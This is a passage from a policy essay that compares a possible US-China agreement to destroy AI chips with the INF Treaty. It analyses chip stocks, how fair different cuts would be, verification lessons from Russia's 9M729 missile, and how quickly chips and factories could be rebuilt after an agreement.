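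| Each keeps none | 14.4 million ($317 billion) | 2 million ($44 billion) | None / none |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Using that figure would lower the estimates of both countries' stocks by about a seventh without changing the ratio between them.

Cutting equal numbers of chips would favor the United States, much as the Soviet offer of "equal reductions" in 1983 favored Moscow. Cutting equal percentages would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, so China would probably object. An equal ceiling would erase that lead, and American owners would bear nearly all the losses. Its effect on China would depend heavily on the size of China's stock, which is uncertain. If China has 1 million H100-equivalents, a ceiling of 2 million would let it double its capacity, but if it has 2.8 million, it would have to scrap 800,000. A ceiling of zero,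 like the one the INF Treaty set for the missiles it covered, would let negotiators agree on a fair result without settling the starting numbers.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as much as the whole Chinese stock in the table. A ceiling that looked moderate when talks began could require far deeper American cuts by the time the two governments signed.

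### Whether Washington would take Moscow's part

In a chip agreement, the United States would have to destroy more than its rival, as the Soviet Union did under the 1987 INF Treaty, and the imbalance would be larger. The Soviet Union destroyed 2.2 missiles for every American one. If the United States and China scrapped all their AI chips, the United States would destroy about seven for every Chinese one.

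It is not clear what Washington would get in return. China has nothing like the Pershing II, which worried Moscow far more than its small numbers suggested. China's strongest leverage is probably its control of critical minerals. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes an understanding that Washington would hold off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals. But a threat to withhold minerals is more likely to win China access to chips than to persuade the United States to destroy its own. Washington would have a better reason to accept the larger loss if it shared Scher's fear of uncontrolled superintelligence, because it would then value the restraint it got from China in return.

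If the deployment explanation is right and NATO won the INF Treaty by deploying missiles first, a government might conclude that it should build more data centers to trade away later. The missiles could sit in their bases during four years of talks, but a government would probably use its extra chips to train more capable models in the meantime.

Cutting both sides to zero would be less equal for AI chips than it was for missiles, because the United States could rebuild much faster than China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. If both countries scrapped all their AI chips and then resumed production at 2026 rates, Nvidia would produce more than 25 times as much new capacity as Huawei. Other manufacturers on both sides would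 change this ratio somewhat, but China could still end up further behind than it was before the agreement. Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory would not close the gap. Even if China smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

### Do limits protect the leaders?

Countries with fewer weapons have long complained that arms control protects those with more. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. China takes a related position today. It has more than 600 warheads and wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make large reductions before it accepts any limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

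AI safety limits are open to the same charge. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict new training while letting owners run their existing models, so American companies would keep the best models and most of the chips to run them. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States was citing the danger to stop others from catching up.

Destroying, rather than monitoring, the leader's own hardware is a better answer to this suspicion. If the United States shredded half its chips in front of Chinese inspectors, it would lose $158 billion worth of hardware, which is hard to explain as a trick to preserve its advantage. Inspectors could also verify the destruction, unlike the nuclear powers' 1968 promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

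The INF Treaty, however, did little for countries that were not superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up one way of delivering nuclear weapons, but even without the 4,000 warheads that the banned missiles could have carried, they had more than 50 times as many warheads as Britain, France and China combined.

A partial chip agreement could have the same result. If the United States and China each destroyed half their stock, the United States would keep 7.2 million H100-equivalents. All other countries together have about 3.6 million, some of which American companies own. The leaders would also keep their trained models, chip designs and experienced engineers. If they still had access to chip factories, they could rebuild faster than anyone else could catch up.

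Deeper cuts would weaken this objection but create another problem. After a 75 percent cut, the United States would have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, the same as all the countries outside the agreement combined. After a 90 percent cut, it would have well under half as many as they do. The United States and China would then have a strong motive to stop those countries from building up, and those countries could accuse them of protecting their own position.

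On balance, the objection is stronger than the argument that destruction shows good faith. Scrapping chips would prove that the leader had accepted a loss, but not that it had given up its lead. To prove that, the leader would also have to give up or share its means of making more chips. The INF Treaty never required this for missiles in general.

### Where US-China talks stand

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had announced no joint limits on chips. At their September summit in Washington, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House calls the latter the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry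 calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

The channel still needs practical rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to do so. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might trigger a report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

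Others think the American lead helps diplomacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan also called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)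 reports that, also on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

American chip policy was moving toward tighter control of China's supply rather than shared limits. That week the Commerce Department published interim rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. Such access was the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. Beijing warned that it might retaliate.

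The nearest Cold War parallel to the incident channel is the hotline Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, 24 years before they signed the INF Treaty. By 1981, American and Soviet negotiators were exchanging proposals about particular missiles. Trump and Xi had announced nothing comparable about chips when they left Shenzhen. They expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

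## Rebuilding, violation and withdrawal

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their missiles but kept the engineers, factories and related weapons they would need to build more. The United States and Russia have since deployed new missiles of the kind the treaty banned. Governments that scrapped AI chips would run the same risk, and chip factories could replace the chips much faster than the Soviet Union could have replaced its SS-20s. The value of destruction therefore depends largely on breakout time, which is how long a country would need to regain the banned capability after abandoning an agreement.

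### How the treaty ended

The inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, but the ban on INF missiles had no end date. In February 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that the treaty bound Russia and the United States while other countries could build whatever they liked. According to American intelligence, Russia was probably already developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range.

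According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia apparently began deploying the disputed missile, the 9M729, in December 2016. Moscow denied everything until the United States published the missile's name in late 2017. It then acknowledged the 9M729 but said it was an upgrade of a permitted short-range missile and had flown less than 480 kilometers at its maximum range. Russia also complained that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

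On 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's absence from the agreement. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its obligations the same day. The treaty ended six months later, on 2 August.

Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise on 4 August 2025.

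### Catching the 9M729 without inspectors

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the 9M729. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometers, as if testing a permitted short-range weapon. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

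American analysts could detect the violation only by recognizing that both sets of tests used the same missile. The United States later gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that built the missile and its launcher, but it has not said publicly how it obtained this information. Satellites, radar and human sources could all have contributed.

The old inspections probably would not have caught the missile sooner. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, and the Americans at Votkinsk were monitoring the gate of a different manufacturer's plant. Even if an inspector had measured a 9M729, they would have learned its length but not its range.

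A company could use the same trick to get around an AI agreement. It might develop a fast processor for permitted scientific work and, in a separate project, fast links for ordinary servers. Inspectors who reviewed each project alone might approve both, although the two products together would make a good training cluster.

### Why the commission could not settle it

The treaty's Special Verification Commission met about the 9M729 in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute. The commission consisted of the treaty's members and had no judge who could rule against one of them, so it could settle a dispute only if the accused government agreed.

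The violation was also hard to prove publicly because the United States withheld details that might have revealed its intelligence methods. It did not publicly explain the two-launcher scheme until four years after its first accusation, and in the meantime Russia could call the charge a fabrication.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range, if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of arms control, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. A demonstration flight would not have confirmed this either, because the crew could have loaded less fuel.

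The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over X-rays at Votkinsk within weeks, at a time when both wanted the treaty to succeed. By 2019 the United States had decided to leave the treaty, and Russia would not admit to violating it.

MIRI's draft agreement might run into the same deadlock. If inspectors accused the United States or China, the accused government would at first hold half the seats on the Executive Council. A technical finding about a chip would at least be easier to check than one about a missile's range, since inspectors from several countries could run the same test calculation on the chip.

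### What each side has deployed since

The United States test-fired a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. The missile closely resembled the ones that American crews had sawn in half 30 years earlier. The Navy had kept its Tomahawks, so the Army mainly needed a new launcher. Its Typhon system, which fires Tomahawks from a trailer, entered service in 2023, and the Army sent a battery to the Philippines the following year.

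Russia has a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, in addition to the 9M729. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, writes that it is probably the first two stages of a Yars-type intercontinental missile with a new payload of up to six nuclear warheads. Lewis and two colleagues estimate its range at about 3,500 kilometers. The Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-20, builds the Yars.

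Russia first fired an Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. A second struck a state enterprise in Lviv in January 2026. It was probably carrying dummy warheads, according to a Ukrainian official quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Putin sends warning to Ukraine and West* (2026). A third attack followed in May. All three did little damage, and the nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig thought the Lviv strike was mainly a signal to the West.

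Lewis's team used commercial satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometers from the Russian border as the Oreshnik missile's likely base in Belarus. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshniks was in Belarus, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. In October 2026, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости also described the missile as stationed there in *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"*.

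Neither country appears to have deployed banned missiles between 1991 and 2016, a gap of about 25 years. Destruction alone cannot explain such a long gap, since the US Army fielded the Typhon about four years after the treaty ended and Russia could build the Oreshnik from parts of a missile it already made. For most of the 25 years, both governments had little wish to rebuild.

### What "zero known major failures" covers

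The 9M729 case appears in a broader review by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker divided nuclear agreements into three categories and found "zero known major failures" in the strongest widely used verification system in each:

- For agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, this was the IAEA's full safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places.
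- For agreements between Washington and Moscow, it was the system used in the INF Treaty, START I and New START.
- For nuclear test bans, it was a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions.

Baker counts the 9M729 case as a success because the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. About five years after the first accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of them, compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union had scrapped under the INF Treaty.

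The speed of detection is less impressive. Baker says the United States raised accusations about five years after development began, but if development began in the mid-2000s, as Coats said, the delay was closer to eight years. Intelligence agencies deserve most of the credit for the detection, since the inspections had ended long before.

Weaker verification systems have failed. Before the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Governments strengthened the rules after discovering this in 1991.

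The strongest systems have also had few serious tests. Baker notes that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the largest possible violation, which was to keep far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed. Even if the systems had caught all of three serious attempts, the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The count would also leave out any attempts that nobody discovered.

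Missile violations are also easier to detect than AI violations. As Baker points out, a country had to fly banned missiles over banned distances to maintain or improve them, and other countries could watch those flights. AI training happens indoors, and although a large data center's heat and power use may be visible from outside, they look much the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

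Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. The preparation includes secure methods for checking chips and an early inspection system that governments can later strengthen. Governments' track record of detecting violations gives this conclusion some support, but it is little evidence of whether they could stop a violation in time, and Russia still has the 9M729.

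### If the chip factories keep running

An AI chip agreement would leave less time to respond, because most of the hardware is new. If sales of computing capacity kept growing at Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5-fold a year and few chips wore out, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate, so about 60 percent of it would be less than a year old at any time.

Suppose the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, and governments destroy a share *d* of it without changing the factories' production schedule. After *t* years the factories have added *g*ᵗ − 1 times the original stock. With the surviving share, 1 − *d*, the total is *g*ᵗ − *d*. It returns to its old level after

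*t* = ln(1 + *d*) / ln *g* years.

If the stock doubles each year, replacing 90 percent of it takes about 11 months. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes a little over eight.

The Soviet Union, by comparison, took about 11 years to build its 654 SS-20s, or roughly 60 a year. Replacing them all at that pace would have taken another 11 years, though a crash program could have been faster.

The formula assumes that factories can get enough materials, that buyers can afford the new chips and that the empty data centers still have power. It also describes the world as a whole. Chinese companies would need much longer if they could buy only Chinese chips, while American companies might recover sooner by outbidding other buyers.

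### If algorithms keep improving

Now suppose that governments stop chip production completely but allow research to continue. Better algorithms would let the surviving chips do more. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor *a* each year, the surviving share can match the old stock's training ability after

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *d*)) / ln *a* years.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. One from 2024 put it at about 3, and a highly uncertain one from Epoch AI in December 2025 put it at about 6. The table shows the recovery times for both situations.

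| Share of chips destroyed | Production continues, stock doubles yearly | Production continues, stock grows 2.5-fold yearly | Production stops, algorithms improve 3-fold yearly | Production stops, algorithms improve 6-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 5 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 8 months | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 12 months | 9 months | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

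If both continued, with 2.5-fold growth in the stock and threefold improvement in algorithms, the world would recover from a 90 percent cut in about five and a half months.

The recovery times based on algorithmic progress could be too short. Researchers use chips to test their ideas, so destroying 90 percent of the chips would probably slow that progress. Some improvements may also help only very large training runs, which would be impossible with the few chips left. The surviving chips would also gradually fail. If 5 percent failed each year and algorithms improved threefold a year, recovery from a 90 percent cut would take 2.2 years instead of 2.1.

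But AI systems that could do much of the research themselves might speed it up. In both columns, recovery also means being able to train a model as good as the best one at the time of the cut again. Without the cut, developers would have trained much better models by then.

These recovery times show why Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as chips.

### Would rebuilding the industry take a decade?

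Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. How plausible this is depends on how much of the industry governments dismantle.

**Rebuilding only the chip plants.** TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. The company builds faster in Taiwan, where experienced contractors and suppliers are nearby.

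Once running, a single plant could replace the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in 21 months if it processed 20,000 wafers a month, the capacity TSMC first announced for Arizona. This would take about 420,000 wafers, at 60 H100 dies per wafer with 80 percent of them working. Construction and production together would take a little over five years, assuming that memory and packaging plants are ready at the same time. Newer designs would shorten production because they get more computing out of each wafer.

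Rebuilding would be much slower if ASML's lithography machine factories were gone too. ASML began work on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used the machines for large-scale production around 2019. A second attempt would be quicker because engineers now know that the method works, and many of them know how to build the machines.

China's effort gives some idea of how much quicker. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype in Shenzhen after about six years of work. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Either date would mean about a decade of work in total, and China could still buy many parts abroad.

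SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older machines, without extreme ultraviolet lithography. To delay rebuilding by a decade, governments would therefore have to scrap or closely control many older plants too, some of which make chips for cars, phones and household appliances. This would hurt far more industries than destroying AI chips would.

A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate of the rebuilding time if governments dismantle the companies that make chipmaking machines and keep control of the older plants, but rebuilding would be faster if they close only the factories that make AI chips. The time also depends on whether the engineers stay available, which is why Krueger would accept surveillance of the industry's former workers.

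Better algorithms could still shorten the delay. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. To keep the world below its previous training capacity for that long, governments could leave only about 340 of the 20 million H100-equivalents. With a sixfold improvement each year, they could not leave even one. Neither rate is likely to hold for a decade under such conditions, but the calculation shows that a ten-year delay requires governments to restrain research too.

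### Models that outlast their chips

Trained models would survive all of this, because their owners could keep copies on ordinary drives that inspectors might never find.

A saved model stores the result of an enormous amount of computing, which its owner never has to repeat. After breaking an agreement, the owner could use its new chips to improve its best existing model.

A saved model works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips, whereas an engineer with a missile's blueprint still has to build the missile. If a country kept or rebuilt 1,000 H100s, it could run about 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each on 16 chips, and each copy could handle many tasks at once. Those copies could help write software, design new chips or plan the reconstruction of a factory. This might shorten the rebuilding times above, though nobody has measured by how much.

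Governments could reduce the danger by requiring developers to store their most capable models only in monitored facilities. This would work best for unreleased models stored in only a few places. It could not recall models that anyone can already download, or a copy that an intelligence agency stole before the agreement.

Saved models are less useful for keeping up with a rival that is still training new ones. But if both sides stop at about the same point, each begins any later race with its best model intact. Destroying chips cannot return the two countries to where they were before they trained those models.

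### When cheating could decide the contest

The usual objection to comparing chips with missiles is that a country could gain far more by successfully cheating on a chip agreement than on a missile treaty. Even if the United States had never found the 9M729, fewer than 100 extra missiles would not have changed the nuclear balance much. In early 2017 James Mattis, then the nominee for secretary of defense, said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage."

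A government close to building AI that could do AI research might see much more to gain from violation or withdrawal. Scher and colleagues think such systems could improve one another and reach well beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the arrival of such systems range from 2028 to 2033.

A cheat with a probability *p* of being stopped expects to benefit, and so is not deterred, when (1 − *p*) times its gain is greater than *p* times its punishment. If the chance of being stopped is 90 percent, the gain must be more than nine times as large as the punishment. A secret batch of missiles would rarely be worth that much, but a decisive lead in AI might be, especially if the winner expected to become too powerful to punish.

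Fear could push a government in the same direction. Baker notes that weak verification also gives countries a reason to cheat before their rivals do. During the 9M729 dispute, the United States could keep complying for years without serious danger, but a government that suspected a secret AI project might not feel able to wait even one year.

There are two good replies to this objection. First, Scher points out that an uncontrollable superintelligence would not benefit whoever built it first. This deters cheating only if the government believes it, and officials who have just decided to cheat probably do not. Second, a government that cheats still needs a large amount of hardware, which takes time to build and is difficult to hide once it is running.

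If the second reply is right, the factories matter more than the chips. If governments destroyed every AI chip in the world and the factories then returned to their old output, which had been increasing the stock 2.5-fold a year, they could replace the capacity of Colossus 2 in about three weeks. A country that needed only one large cluster to build a dangerous model would not have to wait for the whole stock to recover. Its rivals would still have more warning than if the chips had been kept under monitoring and the country seized them.

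The objection is therefore convincing against an agreement that destroys chips but doesn't restrict their production. It is weaker if governments also control the chip factories, because a violator would then need either years of visible factory construction or a stock of chips hidden from the start.

An AI agreement would also need a different exit clause. The INF Treaty let a country leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If chipmakers resumed their old production schedule on the day a government gave notice, they could replace about 58 percent of a completely destroyed stock within those six months. A rule against restarting production during the notice period would help only if governments obeyed it, and in 2019 the United States and Russia both suspended their INF obligations on the day the notice period began.
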